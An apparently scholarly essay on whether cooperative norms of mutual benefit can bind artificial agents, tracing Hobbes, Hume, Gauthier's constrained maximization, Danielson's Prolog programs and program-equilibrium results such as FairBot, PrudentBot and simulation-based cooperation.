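# Could Norms of Mutual Benefit Bind Artificial Agents?

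## Social dilemmas and norms based on mutual benefit

Many moral rules, such as keeping promises and leaving a neighbour's goods alone when nobody is watching, can require people to give up something they want. One long tradition in moral philosophy holds that people accept such rules because everyone gains when all follow them. A cooperative norm, in this sense, is a shared rule that requires each party to forgo some individual gain so that all do better than they would without the rule. Thomas Hobbes and David Hume gave the classic accounts in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and both were writing about human beings.

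The same question now arises for artificial agents, meaning software systems that act as if they pursue goals, whether or not they are conscious. Such an agent usually acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose instructions it carries out. Suppose a hospital uses one agent to buy supplies and a manufacturer uses another to sell them. Every pound the buyer saves on price is a pound the seller loses, even if both agents run on the same underlying model, because their instructions differ. Other agents may differ more deeply, since developers train them towards different ends and training can produce unintended goals. People dealing with each other can usually rely on some shared feeling, but nobody can assume that artificial agents share values with each other or with people. A norm that works only among parties who already care about the same things may therefore be of little use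 in these dealings. Norms that each party has its own reasons to keep would be more useful, if any exist.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma shows why such norms are hard to establish. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) also gives a version closer to ordinary trade. Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one, but each would prefer the other's color. They must each decide separately whether to hand over their cap or keep it.

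Say that each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2. If both hand over their caps, each ends up with 2. If both keep them, each has 1. If only one hands a cap over, the keeper has both caps, worth 3, and the giver has nothing. Handing over is the cooperative action; keeping is the uncooperative one, which game theorists call defecting. Bill's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
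|---|---|---|
| Bill cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Bill defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Rose hands over her cap, Bill gets 3 by keeping his and 2 by giving it up. If she keeps hers, he gets 1 by keeping his and 0 by giving it up. Defection is his best reply to either action, so he doesn't need to predict what Rose will do, or even know what she wants. Rose is in the same position, so both keep their caps and get 1, although both could have had 2.

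A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in this game. If both players cooperate, either can raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player can raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting. If both defect, a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0.

The argument needs only two parties with different goals and payoffs in this order. They don't have to be selfish. Bill's numbers could measure lives saved by one charity and Rose's acres of forest saved by another, and each would still defect. A situation like this, with two or more parties, is called a social dilemma. Each party gains by not cooperating, yet all are worse off if none cooperates than if all cooperate.

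Talking beforehand does not help by itself. If Bill and Rose both promise to swap, their promises change neither the payoffs nor the best reply. For them to swap, either something must change the payoffs, or they must be players who do not simply pick the best reply.

"Mutual benefit" also needs a point of comparison, and there are two obvious ones. The disagreement point is what each party gets if bargaining fails, and the no-interaction baseline is what each would have had if they had never met. Bill and Rose would keep their caps in either case, so for them both are 1 each. In other cases the two differ a great deal. Hume, in *Of the obligation of promises*, compares a wounded man who promises a surgeon a fee with a man who promises money to a robber. The surgeon's patient ends up better off by both comparisons, but the robber's victim is better off only relative to the disagreement point.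 Whoever can make the disagreement point worse for the other side can therefore extract an agreement that "benefits" both. John Rawls described the result as "to each according to his threat advantage", a phrase that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* uses for a standing problem with theories of this type.

### Hobbes and the Foole

Hobbes's argument in *Leviathan* (1651) starts with people who have no government. They are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting or by joining with others. Goods are scarce, each person may do whatever they judge necessary to survive, and each has reason to strike before somebody else does. The result is a war that is bad for everyone. Reason therefore recommends rules for escaping it, which Hobbes called laws of nature. They come down to seeking peace and giving up some of one's freedom if others will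 do the same.

The third of these laws is that people should keep the covenants they make. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of the same book, Hobbes says that justice consists only in keeping valid covenants. But a covenant of mutual trust is not valid while either side has cause to fear that the other will not keep it. So there must first be a power that can punish a breach by more than anyone could gain from it. In the cap game, a fine of more than 1 on every defection lowers the lone defector's payoff from 3 to below 2 and the mutual defector's from 1 to below 0, so cooperation becomes the best reply to either action.

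Scholars still disagree about whether Hobbes's war is a prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, some trace the conflict to short-sightedness and others to passions such as pride and envy. The philosopher Jean Hampton argued that Hobbes's account faces a problem whether passions or rational calculation cause the war. If passions cause it, people will still have them after making peace, and will break the peace. If rational calculation causes it, the same calculation will give people a reason not to keep the agreement that was supposed to end it. The sovereign's punishments can solve this problem only once there is a sovereign, and people have to covenant with one another to set one up.

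Hobbes himself put the problem in its sharpest form through a character he called the Foole. The Foole accepts that covenants exist and that people call it unjust to break them. But he asks why anyone should keep a covenant when they would gain more by breaking it, and he presses this hardest when breaking it would bring them so much power that they no longer need to fear anybody. If Rose has already handed over her cap, Bill gets 2 by keeping his side of the agreement and 3 by breaking it, so the Foole would break it.

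Hobbes limited his reply to cases where the other party has already performed, or where some power exists to compel performance. He argued first that we should judge an action by what the agent could foresee, so a breach that would normally ruin the person who commits it does not become reasonable because that person was lucky. He also argued that nobody can survive the state of war without allies. Someone who shows that he thinks it reasonable to cheat those who help him can enter a society, or stay in one, only through the mistakes of its other members, and it is foolish to stake one's life on such mistakes.

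This argument is good where its two factual assumptions hold. The first is that breaches come to light. Hobbes wrote as though breaking a covenant shows everyone the breaker's attitude, but a breach can be secret. Plato had already raised this point with the story of a ring that makes its wearer invisible, which Moehler uses to introduce the tradition in *Contractarianism* (2020). The second assumption is that the breaker needs allies. Against the Foole's favourite case, seizing a throne, Hobbes could say only that such attempts cannot reasonably be expected to succeed and that success would teach others to try the same. The odds of success may differ for another kind of agent. The twentieth-century philosopher David Gauthier tried to answer the Foole without relying so heavily on detection, by defending a disposition to keep agreements with others who have it too. The next section examines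 that attempt.

### Hume's circumstances of justice

Hume arrived at similar rules without any founding contract. *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), models rules about possessions on two people who row a boat together although neither has promised anything. I leave your goods alone provided you leave mine alone, and each of us can see that the other has the same interest. The rule gains force slowly as people learn the consequences of breaking it. Hume admitted that a single just act may do harm, as when someone returns a fortune to a miser, but he held that the whole scheme of such acts benefits everybody.

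Promises need something extra, because people can seldom exchange services at the same moment. Hume gives the example of two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days. Each would gain from the other's help, but the one who gets help today will have no motive to return it tomorrow. The other therefore does not offer it, and both lose their harvests. Hume thought the remedy was to invent a form of words, "I promise", by which the speaker accepts the penalty of never being trusted again if he fails to perform. In his account, self-interest is the original motive for keeping promises, and moral approval develops later through education and sympathy with the public good.

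Such rules serve a purpose only under certain conditions, which Rawls later called the circumstances of justice. Hume identified these conditions in *Of Justice*, part of the *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), by imagining what would happen without each one.

Norms of mutual benefit apply when goods are scarce but joint restraint can still produce a gain. At one extreme, nobody claims property in air, because there is enough for everyone, and if caps grew on trees, Bill would gain nothing by keeping two. At the other extreme, after a shipwreck or in a starving city, restraint cannot save people, and Hume thought that the ordinary rules of property then give way to self-preservation. In the terms of the game, cooperation no longer brings anyone more than defection does.

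A social dilemma also requires that generosity be limited. Suppose Bill and Rose each care about the other's payoff as much as their own, so that each tries to maximise the sum. Mutual cooperation is then worth 4 to each of them, a single defection 3, and mutual defection 2. Each does best by cooperating whatever the other does, so the dilemma disappears without any rule or promise. For the same reason, two artificial agents that really share one goal need no norm of this type between them, whereas the hospital's buyer and the manufacturer's seller might need one.

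The last condition is rough equality of power. Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak that they could never resist or make us feel their resentment. He wrote that we ought to treat them gently, out of humanity, but would owe them no justice in the strict sense, and that they could hold no property against us. Nobody needs rules of justice under abundance or perfect generosity, but these creatures badly need protection and have no way to make it worth anyone's while. The stronger party is also an unreliable judge of whether the condition holds. Hume added that Europeans had imagined themselves to be in this position towards American Indians, and had thrown off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. A section late in the report discusses what happens to an agreement when power becomes unequal.

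### Contractarianism and contractualism

Contractarianism, which descends from Hobbes, holds that moral norms are those that self-interested parties would find it rational to agree to and keep. Contractualism, which descends from Kant, holds that they are those that can be justified to everyone affected, whatever their bargaining power. In T. M. Scanlon's version, the best known, an act is wrong, roughly, if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed and unforced general agreement. Contractarians and contractualists both expect people to justify themselves to others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, contractarians see this as merely a way of getting others to do what serves one's interests, while contractualists think moral agents want it for its own sake.

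Contractualists and contractarians disagree about a person who can reason as well as anyone, but whose disability means that caring for her will always take more from others than she can give back. She also has no power to threaten them. Contractualists compare the burden neglect puts on her with the burden care puts on each other person, taken one at a time. Hers is much the heaviest, so she can reasonably reject any principle that permits neglect. For contractarians, the parties are self-interested bargainers, who have no such reason to include her. Some contractarians reply that everyone would want insurance against disability, and that such a scheme would cover her. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people who already know they are healthy have little reason to pay the same premiums as people who know they are not.

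Many readers will take this case as decisive against contractarianism as a complete account of morality, and it is a serious problem for the theory. But contractarianism assumes very little about the parties. Contractualism requires people who already respect one another as equals, and Moehler separates Hume's theory from Hobbes's because Hume's people are benevolent to some degree and come to value their conventions for their own sake. Contractarianism makes none of these assumptions. In Moehler's view, it applies even where moral outlooks conflict or are absent, so long as the parties share some overarching aim such as lasting peaceful cooperation. Moehler has morally divided human societies in mind, but artificial agents with different principals seem to fit the description at least as well, provided that each wants something cooperation supplies.

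### Three senses of "bind"

A norm can bind an agent in three senses. It binds in behaviour if the agent does what the norm requires, whatever the cause. It binds through interest if complying is rational given the agent's own goals, because the agent would lose more than it gained by breaking the norm. It binds as a reason if the agent treats the norm, or the fact that it agreed to it, as counting in itself in favour of compliance, and would give this weight even when breaking the norm would benefit it overall.

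Hobbes and Hume both distinguished self-interested reasons for acting justly from moral ones. For Hobbes, a man who refrains from unjust acts only out of fear may be guiltless but is not just, because "his will is not framed by the justice". Hume called interest the "natural" obligation to justice and the sentiment of right and wrong the "moral" one.

Software can easily be bound by a norm in one of these senses but not in another. A program with a fixed instruction to cooperate will conform even when defection would serve its goals better. An agent with every incentive to comply may miscalculate and defect. As long as compliance serves its interests, an agent bound only by interest will behave exactly like one that treats the norm as a reason, so an observer cannot distinguish them by a clean record. Their behavior differs only when a breach would serve the agent's interests better, which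 is the situation the Foole asked about.

The following sections test whether norms of mutual benefit can bind artificial agents in behaviour and through interest. Whether an agent can also treat a norm as a reason depends on what it can represent and act on. The discussion of the capacities an agent needs to cooperate covers that question.

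## Is it rational to keep an agreement when breaking it pays?

Once Rose has handed over her cap as agreed, Bill gains by keeping his own. Hobbes's reply to the Foole gives Bill a reason to honor the agreement only if other people would find out that he broke it. David Gauthier wanted a reason that would still apply if nobody found out and Bill never faced such a choice again.

For years Gauthier thought there was no such reason. In 1967 he wrote that someone who needs a non-moral reason for being moral cannot have it. He withdrew that claim in *The Incompleat Egoist* (Gauthier 1983), a lecture he gave at Stanford. He now argued that Bill has been considering the wrong choice. Bill should first ask which kind of person does best, because whether Rose hands over her cap depends on what kind of person she takes him to be.

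### Straightforward and constrained maximizers

Gauthier (1986) compared two dispositions in *Morals by Agreement*. A straightforward maximizer takes whichever action is best for him on each occasion. A constrained maximizer keeps fair agreements with people she expects to keep them too, even when breaking them would benefit her more, but defects with anyone else. Gauthier's test of fairness is a rule for dividing gains, which a later section covers.

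The constrained maximizer need not care about Rose. McClennen points out in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (1988) that the constrained maximizer would cooperate even in the last round of a series. A shrewd straightforward maximizer would not, because he cooperates only for the sake of future business.

The same disposition can work in larger groups. In an example from Gauthier's lecture, each of ten people can pay $5 for a unit of some shared good, and each unit brings every one of the ten $1. If all pay, each ends up $5 ahead. But paying costs each person a net $4 whatever the others do, so ten straightforward maximizers pay nothing and get nothing. A constrained maximizer who pays does better than that if at least five of the other nine also pay. She can therefore gain even with four free riders, though she may well object to them as unfair.

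Suppose first that everyone can see everyone else's disposition. In the cap game, a straightforward maximizer gets 1 from every encounter, because nobody cooperates with him. A constrained maximizer also gets 1 from straightforward maximizers, but she gets 2 from others like herself. Although he makes the most of every opportunity he has, she has better opportunities because other constrained maximizers cooperate with her. Gauthier stressed that this holds even for someone who knows she will face only one such situation in her life.

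The argument assumes that other people's behaviour varies with one's own disposition. If Bill instead treats the chance that others will cooperate as fixed, regardless of his disposition, he should be a straightforward maximizer, because he gains an extra 1 each time somebody cooperates. Gauthier rejected this second calculation. The philosopher Howard Sobel, who had pointed out to Gauthier in the 1960s that he was describing the prisoner's dilemma, found flaws in both arguments in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* (1993).

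### When constraint pays

Gauthier assumed only that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, companies and countries may be easier to read than individuals because they often have to deliberate in public.

To work out how good this judgement must be, let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, and suppose that people meet at random. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximizers recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the chance that a constrained maximizer mistakes a straightforward maximizer for one of her own kind, so that he exploits her. In all other encounters, both sides defect and get a payoff of 1.

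A constrained maximizer therefore starts from 1. With probability rp she meets and recognises another constrained maximizer, which raises her payoff by 1. With probability (1 − r)q a straightforward maximizer exploits her, which lowers it by 1. On average she gets

1 + rp − (1 − r)q.

A straightforward maximizer also starts from 1. With probability rq he exploits somebody, which raises his payoff from 1 to 3. On average he gets

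1 + 2rq.

Constraint pays when her average is higher than his, that is, when rp − (1 − r)q > 2rq. Moving the terms in q to one side gives rp > (1 + r)q, and dividing by rq gives

p/q > 1 + 1/r.

If half the population is constrained (r = 1/2), the ratio must exceed 3, meaning that successful recognition must be more than three times as likely as exploitation. If only a tenth is constrained, the ratio must exceed 11. Even when almost everyone is constrained, it must exceed 2.

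If p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, a ratio of 4, the constrained maximizer averages 1.3 in the evenly divided population and the straightforward maximizer averages 1.2. When only one person in ten is a constrained maximizer, the constrained maximizer averages 0.9 and the straightforward maximizer 1.04. The constrained maximizer now does worse than if she had defected against everyone, because most of the people she meets are potential exploiters and she loses more from her mistakes than she gains from her successes.

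With this level of accuracy, the two dispositions do equally well when exactly a third of the population is constrained. If people tend to adopt whichever disposition is doing better, a population that starts above a third will move towards universal constraint, and one that starts below it will lose its cooperators. A few cooperators among many defectors can survive only if they are extremely good judges or deal mostly with one another. Seeking each other out helps because r is the share of constrained maximizers among the people one deals with, which may be much larger than their share of the population.

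Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined this model. In the simple version, two constrained maximizers either recognise each other or both defect. But one may recognise the other without being recognised, and is then exploited by accident. With the payoffs used here, this doesn't lower constrained maximizers' average payoff compared with mutual defection, since the exploiter gains 2 and the victim loses 1. Franssen also considered what values p and q can take. They can't vary independently, because giving more people the benefit of the doubt raises both. If a constrained maximizer trusts everybody, p and q are both 1, and constraint fails in any population.

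Franssen still thought the argument defective. He held that it applies only to a single rational actor who enters a population of people who simply follow rules. This matters for the tipping point because the formula treats r as a given, but if everyone is choosing a disposition, their choices determine r. Each agent does best by matching everyone else, whether the others are constrained or straightforward. Rational agents who choose at the same time could end up in either position, and they can't tell from the formula which to expect.

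*A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) argues that the parties must also have common knowledge of how well each can read the others, so that each knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. If Rose can read Bill but he doesn't realise it, her skill gives him no reason to be honest.

### Pretence and the cost of detection

Bill might do better still by pretending to be a constrained maximizer. Gauthier accepted that pretence could sometimes be the best policy, but denied that it must always be. If other people are too good at spotting it, or keeping it up is too great a strain, Bill can best get the benefits of being trusted by actually being trustworthy.

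Pretending is a strain for human beings, who blush, hesitate and forget which lies they have told, but there is no general reason to expect a program to find it difficult. Among artificial agents, then, Gauthier's reply depends almost entirely on detection, and a modest improvement in mimicry can defeat it. If better mimics raise q from 0.2 to 0.3 while p stays at 0.8, the ratio p/q falls to about 2.7. Constrained maximizers then no longer do better than their rivals in an evenly divided population. They would do so only if they made up more than 60% of it.

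Gauthier expected would-be cooperators to work at reading others and at making their own disposition known, since they would gain from both skills. But in the evenly divided population with p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, constrained maximizers get only 0.1 more per encounter than straightforward maximizers, so checking a partner must reduce their payoff by less than that. Once nearly everyone is a constrained maximizer, there is also less reason to check, because a person who cooperates with everybody does just as well without the effort. If such people become common, a straightforward maximizer can exploit many of them.

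### Can it be rational to act against one's interest?

Suppose detection works, Bill has sincerely become a constrained maximizer, and Rose has seen this and handed over her cap. Why should Bill now hand over his own, when keeping it would still bring him 3 instead of 2?

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier answered that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains a well-known counterexample to this principle. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him irrational for a while, so that threats no longer move him and the robber has nothing to gain by making them. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is not. Similarly, it might be rational for Bill to become someone who keeps agreements, but still irrational for him to keep this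 one.

Much depends on what a disposition is. If it is a mechanism that Bill cannot switch off, it makes him cooperate but doesn't give him a reason to. If it is instead a change in what he wants, so that he now cares about keeping his word for its own sake, handing over the cap is his best action. But his payoffs have then changed, and he is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. Gauthier needs something between the two. Bill must be able to break the agreement, must stand to gain by his own standards if he does, and must still have sufficient reason not to. In the terms of the previous section, the agreement would have to bind him as a reason, and not only in behaviour as a mechanism does.

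The economists Ken Binmore and Robert Sugden doubt that there is a problem here to solve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they object that mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of a true prisoner's dilemma, so rational players cannot reach it. If Bill and Rose can fix their dispositions in advance and show them to each other, they are playing a different game, in which cooperation may well be an equilibrium. But cooperation then depends entirely on the means of fixing a disposition, and Gauthier's critics complain that he never said what it is.

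Gauthier thought his opponents had too narrow a view of practical reason. He agreed that people who choose to become constrained maximizers do so out of self-interest. He called this choice "the egoist's last act as an egoist", because afterwards she no longer decides by asking what will bring her the most. He argued that if people who always ask that question end up with less than people who don't, always asking it is a poor way to pursue one's interests. Critics can accept this as advice about what kind of person to become and still deny that it settles what Bill should do once he has Rose's cap.

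Gauthier came to see that his principle would justify too many acts. If a rational disposition made every resulting act rational, it would be rational to carry out a disastrous threat that had failed to deter anyone, as long as it had been rational to be disposed to make such threats. "Assure and Threaten" (1994) therefore proposes a different test. An agent should carry out a plan if she can still expect to do better by carrying it out than if she had never adopted it. Bill's plan to keep the agreement passes, because handing over his cap leaves him with 2, and he would have had 1 without the agreement. Carrying out a failed threat does not pass, because it leaves the person who made the threat worse off than if he had never made it.

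This test is an improvement because it separates promises from threats without appealing to morality. It also fits the idea of mutual benefit, since it requires people to keep an agreement only if doing so leaves them better off than if they had made none. The Foole will still ask why Bill should compare 2 with the 1 he might have had without the agreement when he could have 3. The test supplies a standard by which keeping the agreement is rational, but it doesn't show that a person who accepts only the ordinary standard is making a mistake.

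According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gauthier stopped describing the parties as maximizers of any kind, constrained or not, in a 2013 article. In his new view, rational agents seek a Pareto-optimal result, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. Mutual defection fails this standard because both players could get 2 instead of 1 by cooperating. Gauthier changed his account of what it is to act rationally without giving the parties any new motive beyond self-interest.

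The change makes cooperation much easier to justify, but it gives up the most ambitious part of the original project. In 1983 Gauthier promised to start from the egoist's own view of reason and argue him out of it. An egoist who never accepted the new account can simply reject the argument. Moehler later objected, similarly, that constrained maximization builds morality into practical reason and so abandons traditional contractarianism. Hampton doubted that people who valued others only for what they could get from them could make themselves comply without some natural inclination to morality.

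So where detection is accurate and cooperators are common enough, Gauthier has a good argument for being an agent who keeps agreements. He has not shown that an agent who can reconsider at the last moment would be irrational to defect. This gap is serious for Bill, but it may matter less for an agent that somebody else designs. The hospital can choose what kind of purchasing program to run, and a program that follows a fixed procedure will not reconsider when a breach becomes profitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds conditional strategies more convincing in this setting for much the same reason. If the program instead recalculates at each step what would serve the hospital best, it is in the same position as Bill.

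### Danielson's programs

In *Artificial Morality*, the Canadian philosopher Peter Danielson (1992) sided with Gauthier on constraint but set out to test the idea by building agents and having them play against each other. He wrote them in Prolog, a programming language based on logic, and let each program inspect the other's strategy before it moved. He insisted that each encounter be a single game with no future dealings, because he regarded cooperation for the sake of later rewards as merely selfish.

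Four types of program matter most for the argument. An unconditional cooperator always cooperates, and an unconditional defector never does. A conditional cooperator, Danielson's version of Gauthier's constrained maximizer, cooperates with any program that will cooperate with it. A reciprocal cooperator cooperates only with programs that would cooperate if it cooperated and defect if it defected.

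In *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, Philipps (1994) uses two merchants to illustrate the difference between conditional and reciprocal cooperation. The conditionally cooperative merchant sells to everyone at a fair price, while the reciprocally cooperative one gives the fair price only to customers who bargain for it.

The payoffs follow directly from these rules. Each row shows what a program gets against the program at the head of the column:

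| | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector | Conditional cooperator | Reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Unconditional defector | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional cooperator | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The reciprocal cooperator scores the same as the conditional cooperator against three of the four types. Against the unconditional cooperator it gets 3 instead of 2, because it can defect without losing the other's cooperation. If each program played one game against every type, including its own, the reciprocal cooperator would average 2, the conditional cooperator 1.75, the unconditional defector 1.5 and the unconditional cooperator 1.

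In Danielson's tournament, which included the prisoner's dilemma and other games, the moral programs did better than their amoral competitors. This supports Gauthier's central claim that agents who can constrain themselves have opportunities that others lack. But Danielson thought the result also exposed a lapse in Gauthier's reasoning. If the point of restraint is to get restraint in return, an agent has no reason to show any to a program that will cooperate regardless.

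A program's tournament score depends heavily on which other programs enter. The reciprocal cooperator outscores the conditional cooperator only because it does better against unconditional cooperators, and without them the two would tie. More generally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any two programs can meet, so there is no complete list of opponents to test a program against, and it remains rather vague what counts as success.

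### Exploiting the unconditional cooperator

Gauthier called the reciprocal cooperator a "moral monster". Danielson replied with an argument about whole populations. As Philipps explains it, conditional cooperators support unconditional ones, whom straightforward maximizers easily exploit. A society that tolerates unconditional cooperators therefore helps sustain the maximizers who exploit them.

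A defector gets 1 more than a conditional cooperator does from meeting an unconditional cooperator, and 1 less from meeting a conditional one. So defectors do better overall once unconditional cooperators outnumber conditional ones. Until defectors appear, both kinds of cooperator get 2 from everyone, so nothing stops the unconditional cooperators from increasing. If reciprocal cooperators replace the conditional ones, defectors can never overtake them, because reciprocal cooperators get 3 from unconditional cooperators, just as defectors do, and also get 2 from each other. The unconditional cooperators do worst and disappear.

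Philipps thought this argument refuted itself when applied to people. It is like killing all the rabbits in a field to starve the foxes. The political equivalent would be to get rid of asylum-seekers so that neo-Nazis have nobody to attack. He took the case seriously because people do argue this way, but concluded that the attempt to derive morality from rationality had failed.

That conclusion is right if morality has to protect the unconditional cooperator. She gets 0 when she meets a reciprocal cooperator, but would have had 1 if they had never met. Norms of mutual benefit don't protect her, because others get her cooperation without having to give anything in return. She resembles Hume's defenceless creatures, who could not make anyone regret mistreating them, except that she is unwilling rather than unable. An artificial agent that helps everyone it deals with, however they treat it,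 would be in the same position among reciprocal cooperators.

Philipps also questioned whether readiness to exploit is more rational than Gauthier's restraint. Bargaining takes time, and he cited the sociologist Max Weber's observation that American department stores prospered by offering everyone the lowest feasible price, so customers had no need to haggle. A seller known never to exploit anyone may gain more in trade than one who overcharges careless customers.

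Another difficulty is that somebody can always add a further layer of conditions. Gauthier's rule responds to what the other party will do, and Danielson's responds to the rule the other party follows. Philipps counted 4 possible rules of Gauthier's kind, 16 of Danielson's and 65,536 at the next level up. One of these refuses to cooperate with reciprocal cooperators and cooperates with everyone else. Agents that followed it would punish those that adopted Danielson's supposed improvement, and if there were enough of them, Danielson's rule would no longer benefit those who followed it. Philipps therefore suspected that the rational rule and the moral rule can be the same only for a time.

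Results from the prisoner's dilemma also don't carry over to every social dilemma. Danielson's tournament included Chicken, a game in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. Philipps describes two farmers whose fields lie behind the same dike as a storm approaches. Each would prefer the other to repair it, but if neither does, both lose everything. With the cap game's numbers, a lone cooperator would now get 1 and mutual defectors 0. A conditional cooperator who refuses to work because his neighbour refuses gets 0, when he could have got 1 by doing the work alone. The "bully", who gives way to tough players but stands firm against those who yield, does well in this game. A more sophisticated bully, who also looks at the other player's rule, differs from Danielson's reciprocal cooperator only in giving way to those who always defect.

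It is also unclear what two conditional agents do when they meet. If each will cooperate only if the other does, they satisfy the rule whether both cooperate or both defect. Philipps thought two conditional cooperators could solve this problem because either can safely go first, but two reciprocal cooperators could not because each has reason to fear that the other will exploit it if it cooperates first. He suggested that players who follow the same rule cooperate by default whenever the rule doesn't settle the matter, and noted that Danielson had proposed a more limited version.

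This is a practical problem for programs, because two of them may keep checking each other forever and never move. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Danielson wrote approximate versions of the conditional and reciprocal cooperators that cooperate with copies of themselves. But his conditional cooperator cannot reach a decision against some opponents.

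## Agents that can read each other's programs

Danielson let his programs inspect each other before they moved, and some of them never reached a decision. Researchers later found several ways for programs to inspect each other and still reach one. Most of this work uses the formulation of the problem from Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004).

Bill and Rose now each submit a program that decides for them whether to hand over their caps. Each program receives the other's text as input before it outputs "cooperate" or "defect". A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, so neither player can gain by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same. Tennenholtz took the idea from the mathematician John von Neumann, who pointed out in the 1940s that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

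Gauthier's critics objected that he didn't explain how people could fix their dispositions. An agent can do this by submitting a program. The other player can also read the program in full, whereas Gauthier's people were only translucent, meaning that others could discern their dispositions but not with certainty. If Rose's program responds to what it reads in Bill's, Bill has a selfish reason to submit a cooperative program. Self-interest then binds Bill to the agreement, and his program behaves as the agreement requires.

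### Cooperating with exact copies

The simplest program that achieves this cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If Bill and Rose both submit it, the texts match and each gets 2. If Bill submits anything else, Rose's program defects and he gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though they play only once.

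This rule is fragile because the texts must match exactly. Andrew Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that adding a comment, which doesn't change what a program does, makes the two versions defect against each other. So would adding a space or reversing the order of the rule to "if the texts differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues compared a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

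Bill and Rose could agree on a text beforehand, but if a hospital and a manufacturer commissioned their agents separately, years apart, the agents would almost certainly have different code. Loosening the comparison makes it easier for a program that defects to pass as a cooperative one. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), the computer scientist described an early tournament in which many entrants checked only whether the other program contained certain words. As he remembered it, the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

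### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that responds to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. Their FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. It searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a formal system made up of the standard axioms for whole numbers and fixed rules of inference. Logicians can encode statements about programs in this system as statements about numbers. As long as the system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

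Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. Each one's behaviour depends on finding a proof about the other, so mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation. They cooperate because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem.

By the theorem, if a formal system proves "if P has a proof, then P is true", it also proves P. The system therefore cannot prove that conditional for any statement P that it cannot prove. This is usually a limitation, closely related to Gödel's result that such a system cannot prove its own consistency, but it is useful for FairBots. Let P be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".

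1. Suppose P had a proof. Then each program's cooperation would have a proof too.
2. Each FairBot would find the proof that the other cooperates, and would therefore cooperate. So P would be true.
3. This reasoning uses only the rules that the two programs follow, so the formal system can reproduce it. It therefore proves "if P has a proof, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P. Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

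These steps don't depend on cooperation being the better outcome. A program could instead cooperate unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, by the same argument with the two actions exchanged, even though it sounds more trusting than FairBot. Filan compared the choice between such programs to setting up a good or a bad self-fulfilling prophecy.

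FairBot as described could search forever, because proofs can be any length. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for searches that stop at a fixed length, and showed that two such programs still cooperate if their limits are high enough. The programs can have different limits, be written in different programming languages and, in many cases, even use different formal systems.

FairBot also cooperates with unconditional cooperators, even though it would score 3 instead of 2 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues considered this a fault and designed PrudentBot to correct it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector. It cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but exploits unconditional cooperators. It closely resembles Danielson's reciprocal cooperator,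 so Gauthier would presumably have called it a moral monster too.

### Cooperating after a simulation

A program could also find out what the other will do by running it. But if each program runs the other on its own source code and copies the result, they will call each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this loop by having the program cooperate with a small probability e without running the other. Otherwise, it runs the other program and copies the result.

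When two of these programs meet, Bill's runs Rose's, which runs Bill's again, and so on. Each stage has probability e of ending the chain, so the chain is certain to end, after 1/e stages on average. If e is 0.05, that is 20 stages. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one before copies it, and the answer passes back up to the start. Rose's program starts its own chain, which ends the same way. Both players therefore always cooperate and get 2.

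Now suppose that Bill submits a program that always defects. With probability e, Rose's program cooperates without looking, and Bill gets 3. With probability 1 − e it runs his program first, finds that it defects, and defects as well, so he gets 1. On average he gets

3e + (1 − e) = 1 + 2e.

This is less than 2 whenever e is below 1/2. At e = 0.05, permanent defection brings him only 1.1.

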